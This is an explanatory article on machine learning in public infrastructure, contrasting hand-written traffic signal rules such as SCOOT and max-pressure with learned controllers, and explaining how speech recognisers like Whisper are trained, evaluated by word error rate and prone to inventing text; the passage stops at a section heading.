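# Machine learning in everyday infrastructure: speech recognition, traffic control and load balancing

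## What it means that no engineer programmed the behaviour

In machine learning, a computer works out part of a program's behaviour from examples or by trial and error, so nobody has to write that part as rules. It is now fairly common in public systems. Speech recognisers use it to turn calls and meetings into text, grid operators use it to forecast demand, and a learned rule has selected speed limits for drivers on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The common description of such software as doing what no engineer programmed it to do is true only of the learned part.

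A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data or to a reward. *Hand-written control* follows rules or formulas that engineers wrote. Much software uses such rules to react to live measurements without having learned anything.

### Four kinds of rule at a road junction

Traffic signals show the difference well because engineers have run them in so many ways. The oldest computerised method is a fixed rule, the timed plan. *SCOOT* (1981), a report by Hunt, Robertson and colleagues at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, describes a plan as a set of times at which the lights turn green and red within a repeating cycle, typically 40 to 120 seconds long. One plan runs for at least 15 minutes and sometimes for hours. Engineers calculate it beforehand from average flows, by hand or with a program that searches for the timings with the least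 delay. Although a computer may have picked the timings, a person can read the finished plan in a minute and know exactly what the lights will do.

A hand-written rule can also adapt to sensor readings. The simplest version is vehicle actuation, which the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "MOVA" signal control system* (1997) calls the standard British method since the Second World War. Each vehicle that crosses a detector during the green extends the green, until there is a long enough gap in traffic or the green reaches a preset maximum.

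SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) does a good deal more. Detectors at the upstream end of each street record how traffic arrives over the signal cycle. From that record, the known travel time down the street and the state of the lights, a written traffic model predicts the queue at each stop line. Three routines then adjust the timings:

- A few seconds before each change of lights, one routine compares making the change earlier, on schedule or later, and applies whichever option leaves the busiest approach least saturated.
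- Once per cycle, another routine tests whether shifting a junction's whole schedule by a few seconds would shorten the queues on the adjoining streets.
- At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, a third lengthens or shortens the common cycle, aiming to keep the most heavily loaded junction at about 90 per cent of its capacity.

Hunt and colleagues estimate that a network of 50 junctions makes about 6,000 decisions an hour just on whether to change the lights earlier or later, and that about two-thirds of these decisions are "no alteration".

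Two other systems belong with SCOOT. SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, is its Australian counterpart. The university lecture *CEE 551 Traffic Science* lists both as adaptive control, meaning that they can change the parameters of the timing plan as well as the length of each green. MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) came out of the same British laboratory as SCOOT in the 1980s and serves single junctions. According to Traffic Signal Design's *Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation*, in free-flowing traffic it clears the queue that built up on red, then keeps extending the green until it calculates that a longer one would not help.

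The term "adaptive" is slightly misleading here because it suggests learning. The signal plan changes over the day, but the procedure for changing it stays the same unless a programmer edits it.

The next case is a hand-written formula with fitted parameters, where a person decides the form of the calculation and some of its numbers are set from measurements. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The controller used a written model of traffic to compute the best division of green time every few minutes. City engineers or the existing equipment supplied most of the model's parameters, and the team could tune the others during deployment.

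In a fully learned component, nobody wrote the mapping from inputs to outputs. Engineers chose a very flexible formula, usually a neural network (a long chain of simple weighted sums), and training set its weights, which may number in the millions. The line between this and a fitted formula is not sharp, but a rough test is whether an engineer could have said beforehand what each number stands for. Many of the numbers in SCOOT come from data, but each has a meaning, such as the traffic flow past a certain detector at a certain point in the cycle. A weight deep in a large network generally has no such meaning.

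### Training, with one number

Training needs a model with adjustable numbers, a source of experience (recorded data or a simulator), and an *objective*, the quantity that training raises or lowers. The computer runs the model with its current numbers, measures the objective, changes the numbers a little in the direction that improves it, and repeats.

The smallest possible case has one adjustable number, *w*. Suppose that the task is to predict how many vehicles are waiting when a light turns green, and that the model is

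predicted queue = *w* × seconds of red.

Start with *w* = 0.1. A measurement arrives: after 20 seconds of red, 4 vehicles were waiting. The model predicts 2, so it is 2 vehicles short. Let the objective be the squared error, (20*w* − 4)², which now stands at 4. Its slope with respect to *w*, the gradient, is 2 × 20 × (−2) = −80. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. Training moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say 0.0005:

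new *w* = 0.1 − 0.0005 × (−80) = 0.14.

The prediction is now 2.8 and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 1.44. Another step takes *w* to 0.164, and further steps bring it towards 0.2, where the error on this measurement is zero.

If we add a second measurement, 10 vehicles after 40 seconds of red, no single *w* fits both. Training to minimise the sum of the two squared errors gives *w* = 0.24, which predicts 4.8 and 9.6 vehicles, both wrong. No engineer chose 0.24, but an engineer did choose to square the errors. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors would have given 0.25 instead.

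This toy example is a hand-written formula with one fitted parameter. Training a neural network applies the same step to every weight at once, using a gradient for each, over a great many examples. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of examples. The model, called a *policy*, maps what a controller observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward for the results. Most systems of either kind stop learning before they go into service.

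### What Samuel wrote and what he left open

The general method is old. *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) quotes a 1962 essay in which Samuel, an IBM researcher, asked for an automatic way of testing "any current weight assignment in terms of actual performance" and a mechanism for altering the weights to improve that performance. He had already built such a program, and his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that it could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play a better game than the person who wrote it.

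Samuel's paper is unusually clear about which parts of the program he wrote and which parts training determined, and it is still a useful guide to what people decide when a machine learns. He wrote the procedure that looks several moves ahead and the code that lists the legal moves, so the program could never pick an illegal move however badly it learned. He scored positions by a weighted sum of features such as control of the centre, and he supplied the list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. Training chose among the features and set their signs and weights. The program did not invent new features because, as Samuel wrote, nobody had yet devised a satisfactory scheme for that.

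Training improves a program's performance on whatever its objective measures, even if that objective is wrong. In Arthur Samuel's checkers program, training did not adjust the weight on having more pieces than the opponent, which defined the task. Samuel observed that if he had reversed the sign of that weight, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have produced "a better and better give-away game".

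So under the four-way division, the founding example of machine learning is a hand-written formula with fitted parameters. Samuel knew this, and contrasted his method with a "Neural-Net Approach", in which learning starts from a randomly connected network. He thought his own method was far more efficient for the time being. Modern speech recognisers and learned controllers mostly descend from the neural-net approach.

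People still choose the inputs, training data and objective in those systems. When a system controls a street, choosing the objective is as much a political decision as a technical one. Vivacity, a British company that sells camera-based traffic sensors, wrote in *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving* (2019) that its signal controller would let a city decide how to rank pedestrians, cyclists, buses and cars, or prioritise cutting emissions near schools over traffic flow. The company was still developing the controller, but it was right to leave these choices to the city.

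People also fix the range of allowed outputs, write the *guards*, which are checks that block or change an output before it takes effect, and decide when to switch the system on. The Chattanooga trial involved no learned controller, but it shows the kind of safeguards that engineers put around any new controller. Wang and colleagues let their algorithm change only how green time was divided, and only from 11:30 to 1:30 on four days in June 2021. Software checked that each new timing was acceptable to the signal controllers before sending it, staff watched the junctions on camera, and the team restored the old timings at the end of each session.

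### The phrase and its source

Writers almost always attribute the usual definition of machine learning, a "field of study that gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", to Samuel and date it to 1959. The World Economic Forum's *What does machine learning actually mean?* (2017), for example, puts the definition in quotation marks and calls him an MIT engineer, although he did the work at IBM.

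The attribution looks wrong, at least as a quotation. According to the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the sentence is a paraphrase that does not appear in the 1959 paper. The nearest thing in the paper is a remark that programming computers to learn from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". That claim is more careful, since it covers only "much of" the effort, and it is about saving labour.

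Some of the familiar wording appears in the literature on genetic programming, a technique that breeds programs by selection. In a 2004 tutorial, Koza, a leading figure in that field, asks how computers can "learn to solve problems without being explicitly programmed" and marks the question as "attributed to" Samuel. *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms* introduces a companion question with the words "Paraphrasing Arthur Samuel". Neither passage presents its question as Samuel's exact words. It is unclear how the question became a definition.

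Under Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, reproduced in the course notes *Definitions of ML*, a program learns if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with experience. This definition avoids the problem and is tidier, but it is perhaps too broad here. SCOOT's timings presumably improve over the first cycles after someone switches it on, as its traffic records fill up, and that could count as learning under a literal reading. Asking who wrote the mapping separates the cases better.

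Samuel would probably have disliked how people now use his name. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that "baffle their programmers". Four months later, in the same journal, Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). The two positions are closer than they sound, because Samuel had put in every instruction of the procedure but not the weights, and he wrote in his abstract that the correct ones were unknown. Partway through one series of games, the program determined that many of the signs it had started with were wrong.

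"Not explicitly programmed" therefore means that no person wrote the mapping from inputs to outputs, and possibly no person could have. It does not mean that the system set its own goal or that its makers had no say in what it can do. It also does not determine who should answer for the results. Philosophers have argued over whether there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning that when a learned system does harm, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible.

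### Reading a rule and testing one

The practical difference is in how the system can be checked. An inspector with SCOOT's specification and code can confirm that the cycle time never leaves its preset bounds, or that no single decision moves a change of lights by more than a few seconds. Those statements hold for every traffic condition, including ones nobody has tested.

Reading a trained network's weights mostly shows what arithmetic it performs. To find out how it responds to a siren or a heavy accent, someone has to test it on one, and the result holds for that case and possibly for similar ones. Samuel's checkers program had only a handful of weights, which he could print, but people still had to watch it play to discover that after 28 games it could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

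Large hand-written programs are also hard to read, and their programmers may not be able to predict what the parts do together. For example, Hunt and colleagues found that SCOOT reliably reached the best timing for each junction and its neighbours. They thought it likely that the whole network then came close to its best, but said that nobody could establish this with certainty. They also warned that their simulations were not a reliable guide to performance on the street, so they used instrumented cars to measure journey times. Hand-written code can also contain unnoticed bugs. A programming error disabled one of Samuel's own routines for part of his tests, which made a comparison he wanted to make less clear. Machine search, on the other hand, sometimes produces short, legible code, as it has for scheduling jobs in data centres.

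The main remaining difference between hand-written rules and learned mappings is how engineers repair them. When a hand-written rule fails, either a line of code departs from what its author intended or the intention itself was mistaken, and an engineer can correct it. A learned mapping has no such line, so engineers instead change the data or the objective and train again, or add a guard. They then repeat the tests, because retraining may have altered behaviour that was fine before.

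### Infrastructure, and what happens when conditions change

All of this matters more when the component is infrastructure, which here means something that many people depend on and few notice, and whose output other systems use. Traffic signal control clearly fits this definition. SCOOT alone was running in more than 170 towns and cities by 1999, when the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* was published.

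A learned model's errors are easy to overlook when other systems use its output. Vivacity said in 2019 that it had installed over 900 sensors, which use machine learning to classify and count road users, and that the counts went into planning models, investment decisions and live road management. If such a sensor regularly misses cyclists, the planning model receives a count that is too low, with nothing to mark it as wrong. The Chattanooga study also relied on a learned model in a small way. Its controller was hand-written, but the team used traffic volumes estimated by machine learning to judge whether the test week was normal.

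In that case, traffic on the road had fallen sharply during the 2020 shutdowns, had risen above its earlier average by the end of that year, and was still changing when the trial began, so Wang and colleagues compared their results only with the weeks immediately before and after. A controller trained on 2019 data and installed there would have been subject to *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a component was trained on and those it is used in.

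Training fixed the one-number predictor's *w* at 0.24 vehicles per second of red. If a new shopping centre doubles the traffic, the predictor will give about half the true queue. No error message will appear, because every step of the calculation still works, so somebody has to compare the predictions with actual queues to discover the error.

Hand-written control can also become outdated. Hunt and colleagues complained in 1981 that the flow data behind timed plans were often months or years old. SCOOT addressed this by continually measuring the flows. It still relied on preset values, such as the rate at which a queue moves off on green, and because these could be wrong, its designers added checks. For instance, if vehicles kept standing over a detector that the predicted queue had not yet reached, the prediction was probably too low. The designers could write that check because they knew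 what the predicted number represented. Engineers can usually check a learned component's output in this way, but seldom the numbers inside it.

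## How a speech recogniser learns to transcribe

Older speech recognisers used a pronunciation dictionary that an engineer could read and correct. Its entry for "knife" would list three sounds, roughly n, ay and f. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes the rest of that design. An acoustic model, fitted to recordings, turned audio into such sounds. The hand-maintained dictionary turned the sounds into words, and a language model supplied the probability of each sequence of words. Developers trained the two models separately, and a search program then looked for the sentence with the best combined score.

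Neural networks first replaced the statistics inside these parts, and later the parts themselves. In an *end-to-end* recogniser, one network maps audio to text, and training adjusts all of its weights towards a single objective. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, credit deep learning with cutting errors by more than half within a decade. Developers no longer need a dictionary, which helps in languages that have none, but they also can't fix a wrongly transcribed surname by adding an entry. End-to-end models do poorly on proper nouns, so commercial products usually add outside information, such as a list of the user's contacts, whose names get a higher score during the search.

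### From sound to vectors

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 with its code and weights, is a convenient example. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it processes sound. A recording enters as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. Every 10 milliseconds, a program takes a 25-millisecond window of the recording and computes how much energy falls in each of 80 bands of pitch. The bands are narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a *spectrogram*, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time and pads shorter clips, so each picture has 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. Engineers wrote the program that makes the spectrogram, and training does not change it.

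The learned part begins with the *encoder*, a neural network that converts the columns into vectors (lists of numbers) that are more useful for telling words apart. Whisper's encoder produces 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio, and in the largest version each vector has 1,280 numbers. The encoder can use the whole clip to compute each vector, so the vector for a mumbled vowel also reflects the consonants on either side.

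The recogniser must then match 1,500 vectors to perhaps 80 words, but ordinary transcripts do not record when the speaker said each word. Often there is no correct match, since some letters, like the k in "knife", make no sound. Recognisers differ mostly in how they get from the vectors to the words.

### Connectionist temporal classification

Alex Graves and colleagues proposed *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) in 2006. It adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments between the sound and the text instead of picking one.

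For each time step, or frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter and for one extra symbol, the *blank*, which means that no new letter starts in that frame. A path is one choice of symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks.

Take a clip with two frames and an alphabet containing only "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in frame one and 0.5 in frame two, which leaves 0.4 and 0.5 for the blank. There are four paths:

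| Frame one | Frame two | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | (empty) |

The probability of the text "a" is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the correct transcript is "a", training changes the weights to increase this total. For instance, raising the probability of "a" in frame one from 0.6 to 0.7 brings the total to 0.85. The training data doesn't need to mark which frame contains the "a".

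Double letters need a blank between them, or the merging rule would turn "see" into "se". With ten frames, 924 different paths collapse to "see", and the number grows rapidly with length. Programs therefore compute the sum without listing the paths. As *Reinterpreting CTC training as iterative fitting* (2019) explains, they build it up one stretch of text at a time, reusing the totals for shorter stretches.

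Multiplying the frame probabilities assumes that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame does not depend on the symbols in the others. The formula therefore does not favour letters that form a word, except through what the encoder has learned about spelling. Graves later proposed the *transducer*, which relaxes this assumption by adding a network that takes the letters output so far as its input. A transducer can also output several letters before moving to the next frame. Both designs process the audio in order, so with a suitable encoder they can transcribe speech as it arrives.

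### The encoder-decoder design and Whisper's training

Whisper has a second network, the *decoder*, which produces the text one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the audio and on all the text so far:

P(text | audio) = P(word 1 | audio) × P(word 2 | word 1, audio) × … × P(end | all the words, audio)

Suppose that someone says "send help". The decoder gives "send" a probability of 0.9, then gives "help" 0.8 with "send" already in place, then gives 0.95 to a marker that ends the transcript. The probability of the whole transcript is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. (Whisper's units are really *tokens*, which are often only parts of words.)

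Before producing each token, the decoder assigns a weight to every encoder vector, with the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted average. This is called *attention*, and it serves the same purpose as alignment in CTC. The weight can fall anywhere in the clip and in any order, but this freedom has a drawback. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite work in which attention models did very poorly on long or noisy recordings, while CTC's left-to-right order helped.

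OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. A typical academic collection of carefully transcribed speech had about 1,000 hours. Radford and colleagues could not check every pair, so they wrote filters. They discarded transcripts entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, which had probably come from other recognisers, and removed most pairs in which the speech and text were in different languages. They also inspected the worst sources by hand and found many transcripts that were partial or misaligned with the audio.

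The training objective was to raise the probability the model gave to each next token in the transcript. Training adjusted the model's weights in the same way as the single number in the queue predictor, but the largest model has 1.55 billion weights.

An early version of the model added plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names to its transcripts. It had been trained on web transcripts that only loosely matched the audio, and many of them named the person talking. Thirty seconds of audio seldom reveal a name, but training rewarded the model for predicting one anyway. The team fixed this with a short extra round of training on transcripts without speaker labels.

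### How silence becomes a sentence

*Invented text*, often called hallucination, means words in a transcript that correspond to nothing in the audio. The encoder-decoder formula shows fairly clearly how such words can arise.

Suppose the input is a 30-second recording of an empty room. The attention weights still add up to one, so the decoder still receives a summary of the audio, and its probabilities for the next token also add up to one. The transcript stays empty only if the end marker is more probable than every word, or if the surrounding software discards the result. If "thank" is the most probable token, the next step starts from "thank". "You" is then very likely whatever the audio contains, and within a few more steps the decoder has produced a fluent sentence.

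Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gives the usual explanation for invented text, which is that the decoder relies on the patterns of text it learned when evidence from the audio is weak. Whisper's outputs fit this account. On 4,421 real clips in which a speech detector found no voice, just over half of the output from Whisper's large-v3 version matched a phrase on a list of known inventions, such as "thank you for watching", which presumably comes from video subtitles. Whisper's developers included segments without speech in the training data, but at a reduced rate.

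Whisper can also output a marker for "no speech". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that this marker is not an independent check, because the decoder that writes the text also produces it. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone was not enough to identify silence. Errors can also spread in long recordings, because Whisper may use the text of the previous 30 seconds as context for the next 30.

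CTC has a natural output for silence, the blank, and the model learns to use it from every pause in the training data. The model's errors therefore tend to be missing words or odd spellings. Dekel, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *NLE*, tested this at IBM by attaching different decoders to the same encoder. They compared plain CTC, a language model that wrote token by token, and a language model that edited the CTC draft in a single pass. Averaged over 19 test sets, the token-by-token system inserted the most words, while the editing system inserted the fewest and deleted the most.

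One example shows how a better language model can make an error harder to notice. A speaker said "both are extremely important", which plain CTC transcribed as "i ar h extremely important". The editor changed this to "these are extremely important", which is still wrong but no longer looks like a mistake.

In *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) trained a transducer at Google on clips of up to about 15 seconds and tested it on YouTube videos as long as half an hour, a simple case of distribution shift. Its errors were mostly dropped words, because on long inputs its blank probabilities became unstable and an empty transcript outscored the correct one. In one video, the search then filled up with short, common phrases, including "subscribe", which nobody had said.

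Newer work confirms that transducers can invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented text in seven recognisers' transcripts of clips from company earnings calls. Parakeet, a transducer from NVIDIA, invented text more often than Whisper large-v3. The comparison covers only hard audio, because the team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Ten stock phrases made up 83 per cent of Parakeet's inventions.

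In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the weak point inside one CTC model and one transducer. Skipping the encoder's last block changed the output on nearly every recording, while skipping a middle block made little difference. They conclude that the output's dependence on the audio is fragile at that last block in both designs, but do not claim to have found the full cause of invented text.

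### Word error rate

Developers usually compare recognisers by *word error rate*. A program lines up the transcript with a human reference, counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate gives every word the same weight, however much an error changes the meaning. If a caller says "do not send the ambulance" and the recogniser transcribes "do send the ambulance", it has deleted one word in five, which is an error rate of 20 per cent, and reversed the meaning. Transcribing "do not send an ambulance" would also give an error rate of 20 per cent, but would probably do no harm.

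Word error rate is an especially poor measure of invented text. It is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, so it cannot be calculated when nobody spoke, and an ordinary test set of speech cannot show what a recogniser does with silence. In very short clips the rate can exceed 100 per cent, because there is no limit on inserted words. In longer clips, correct words can keep the rate low despite an invention. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25 per cent, and concluded that the rate cannot reliably separate transcripts with inventions from those without.

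Formatting also affects the error rate. "You're" and "you are" count as different unless a program standardises both texts before the comparison. Radford and colleagues wrote such a program, and error rates on some test sets fell by up to half. They warned that they might have tuned it to Whisper's transcription style because they developed the two together. It gave similar results to an independently written program on most test sets, but favoured Whisper on a few with many contractions or spoken numbers.

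### Recognisers built on language models

Whisper's decoder learned its English from transcripts. Many newer recognisers instead use a large language model as the decoder, which is a network already trained on a huge amount of text and able to work without audio. Six of the ten highest-ranked systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; figures to March 2026) used one, although the top system had an ordinary decoder. Most of the leading open systems also used a *Conformer* encoder, which combines attention with filters that pick up local patterns in the sound.

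The usual design combines a speech encoder, a language model and a small network between them called the *projector*. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) explains that the projector shortens the long series of sound vectors and converts them into the kind of vector that the language model takes as input for words. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe in which developers train only the projector and leave the language model unchanged.

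Developers still use CTC, which is much faster, and increasingly combine it with a language model. In IBM's Granite Speech, described in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), developers first train the encoder with CTC and then freeze it. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages and offers two versions built on the same kind of encoder, one using CTC and the other a language-model-style decoder. In Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), CTC produces a first draft, and the language model uses both the draft and the audio to produce the final text.

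A stronger language model helps with rare words and unclear speech, but it also introduces new errors. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation, repetition that the audio does not support, omission of large parts of the speech, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Older designs could not make the last of these errors. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) adds that most recognisers built on large language models do well on public benchmarks but often do worse on real industry recordings.

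### Remedies for invented text

The simplest remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and pass on only the parts of the recording that contain a voice. WhisperX, a program built around Whisper, does this. It avoids many of the situations in which the recogniser invents words, but if the detector misses a quiet speaker, that speaker's words never reach the recogniser.

Whisper came with several hand-written checks. If the average log-probability of the tokens in a segment falls below −1, or the text is so repetitive that it compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, the software tries again and chooses tokens more randomly. Another rule combines the no-speech probability with the average log-probability to decide whether a segment is silent. Adding that rule lowered the average word error rate on long recordings from 10.6 to 10.2 per cent, a modest gain that does not measure how much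 invented text the rule removed. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested some of Whisper's decoding settings and found them only a limited solution.

Some operators also delete from the finished transcript phrases that Whisper is known to invent when nobody is speaking, such as "thank you for watching". But people do say these phrases. Zolkepli found that about a fifth of Whisper's outputs on clips with real speech also matched a list of these phrases, so deleting them is safe only if another check has already shown that nobody spoke.

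Safeguards also depend on the software that runs the model. vLLM is a program that companies use to run models at scale. According to Zolkepli, it does not offer Whisper's thresholds for silence, repetition or low probability. An operator who moves Whisper to vLLM therefore runs the same learned model without those checks.

Other teams have therefore changed the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained three of the decoder's attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) on noise paired with empty transcripts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns in the encoder's internal numbers that accompany invented text, and shifted those numbers while the model was running, without retraining Whisper. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on silence, noise and synthetic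 recordings of voices actually saying the stock phrases.

| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Clips without speech that produced text, before and after | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| *Calm-Whisper*, three attention heads | 99.97% → 15.51% | word error rate up by 0.06 to 0.07 points |
| *Calm-Whisper*, whole decoder | 99.97% → almost 0% | word error rate up to 100% |
| Aparin and colleagues, shifted internal numbers | 86.88% → 27.33% | small rise in word error rate |
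| Zolkepli, noise and spoken stock phrases | 99.9% → 47.8% | word error rate up from 3.5% to 4.1% |

These teams used different audio and different rules for what counts as invented text, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. It does show that testing on silence alone could easily mislead a developer. A model that never outputs anything would get a perfect score, and the model whose whole decoder was retrained comes close to never outputting anything.

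A Malay version of Whisper, which its developers trained with extra non-speech audio, shows a milder form of the same trade-off. It produced words on 9.3 per cent of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7 per cent for the version it was built on. But when a speaker actually said one of the stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase only 41 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent for the earlier version.

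Zolkepli's spoken examples were meant to fix this, and they raised the recovery of such phrases from 69.8 to 82.7 per cent. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these examples, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recovery in 32. This is good evidence for the idea, although it comes from one company researcher's own benchmark. The model in the table belongs to one of the two pairs in which the examples did not reduce invented words. The matching model trained without them invented words on only 15 per cent of the voice-free clips, but recovered 51 per cent of the real phrases.

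A recogniser that invents text when nobody is speaking can pass this fault on to another. Developers often train smaller or newer models on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out the invented text. Zolkepli argues that the new models still invent text, because the filtering leaves them with hardly any clips whose correct transcript is empty. This is plausible, and at least one later developer, NVIDIA, now adds non-speech audio to its training data for this reason.

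Some developers of recognisers built on language models change the training objective. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of one minus the word error rate. If hand-written rules detect repeated, non-existent or translated text, the reward becomes −1 however many words are correct. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) instead constrains training so that the encoder's output stays close to the sound. It reports invented text in 0.003 to 0.261 per cent of samples, depending on the kind of speech, while the highest figure for any rival was 1.778 per cent. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports that adding a reinforcement learning stage reduced the rate on Mandarin from 0.003 to 0.002 per cent. These rates are far lower than those in the table because the test sets consist of speech, and they give little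 idea of what the same models would write when nobody is speaking.

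## How a traffic controller learns its rule

Developers can train a speech recogniser on transcripts because people have already written down the right answers. Traffic control has no such record, because a junction can use only one signal setting at a time and nobody knows whether another would have worked better. Reinforcement learning instead tries many settings, nearly always in a simulator, and scores the results.

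### Observation, action, reward and return

At every step, the policy receives an *observation*, such as the length of each queue, and selects an *action*, such as which direction gets the green light. The simulator moves the traffic forward, and a formula that the developers wrote turns the result into a reward. The objective is the *discounted return*, which adds up the rewards for this step and all later ones but gives less weight to distant ones:

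return = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The developers set γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the north–south road at a junction has the green light and 3 vehicles waiting, while 12 wait on the east–west road. To keep the arithmetic simple, no more vehicles arrive. A green light that stays on lets up to 6 vehicles through per step. One that has just come on lets only 2 through, because the yellow and all-red periods take up most of the step. The reward is minus the number of vehicles still waiting when the step ends.

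| Choice | Reward at each step | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear north–south, then switch | −12, −10, −4, 0 | −24.2 | −13.0 |
| Switch to east–west now, return later | −13, −7, −3, −1, 0 | −22.5 | −13.7 |

Switching now leaves one more vehicle waiting after the first step, but it clears the long queue sooner. With γ at 0.9, switching has the better return, so training would favour it. With γ at 0.1, the return depends almost entirely on the first step, so training would favour clearing north–south first.

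A policy network starts with random weights and outputs a probability for each action. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to improve it. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the return from each situation. Suppose the critic predicts a return of −24 for the junction above, and a simulated run in which the lights switch at once has a return of −22.5. That is 1.5 better than predicted, so training changes the policy's weights to make that choice more likely. The method also limits how much the policy can change in one update, to keep learning stable.

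### Max-pressure, a hand-written rule for the same decision

Engineers can also write a rule that picks the next green light from the queues. Researchers have closely studied one such rule, *max-pressure*, which has no trained weights. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for radio networks, which gives priority to the link with the largest difference between the sender's backlog and the receiver's. Two groups independently adapted the method to road junctions in 2012 and 2013.

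The pressure of a traffic movement is the queue waiting to make it minus the queue on the road it leads into. If that road splits, the formula weights each queue there by the share of vehicles that join it. The controller adds up the pressures in each group of movements that can share a green light and gives the green to the group with the highest total.

In the junction above, suppose that 10 vehicles are queuing on the road beyond the east–west light and that the road beyond the north–south light is empty. The pressures are

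- east–west: 12 − 10 = 2
- north–south: 3 − 0 = 3

so north–south keeps the green, although the other queue is four times as long. Most of the east–west vehicles would only join another queue. If the road beyond drains to 4 vehicles, the east–west pressure rises to 8 and the light switches.

Anyone with the queue lengths can check this by hand. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) points out that the rule also needs no communication with the rest of the network, so a city could install it one junction at a time.

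The basic max-pressure formula ignores the time lost in switching, which hardly mattered for radio links. With empty roads beyond the junction and queues of 7 and 6, it gives the green to the queue of 7 even if the light has to change. A policy trained on the reward in the earlier example would learn to account for the lost time, because every needless change leaves more vehicles waiting. Engineers using max-pressure have to add a rule by hand, such as a minimum green time.

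Max-pressure does have a mathematical proof behind it. If the network could serve a given level of traffic under any control at all, max-pressure keeps the queues from growing without limit. Al Asif and colleagues list what the proof assumes:

- vehicles leaving one queue join the next instantly;
- queues take up no space, so a road never fills up;
- every turning movement has its own queue;
- the share of drivers making each turn is fixed.

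Real roads break all four assumptions. For example, a full road blocks the junction behind it. One variant in the software collection *sumoITScontrol* (2026) deals with this by dividing each queue by the number of vehicles the road can hold. The proof therefore gives less assurance about real streets than it may seem to, although a trained network usually has no such proof.

Some designs combine the two approaches. MPLight, a learned signal controller from 2020, uses pressure as both its observation and its reward. Its network learns which light to choose, but the hand-written pressure formula defines a good result.

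### One policy for 67 speed signs

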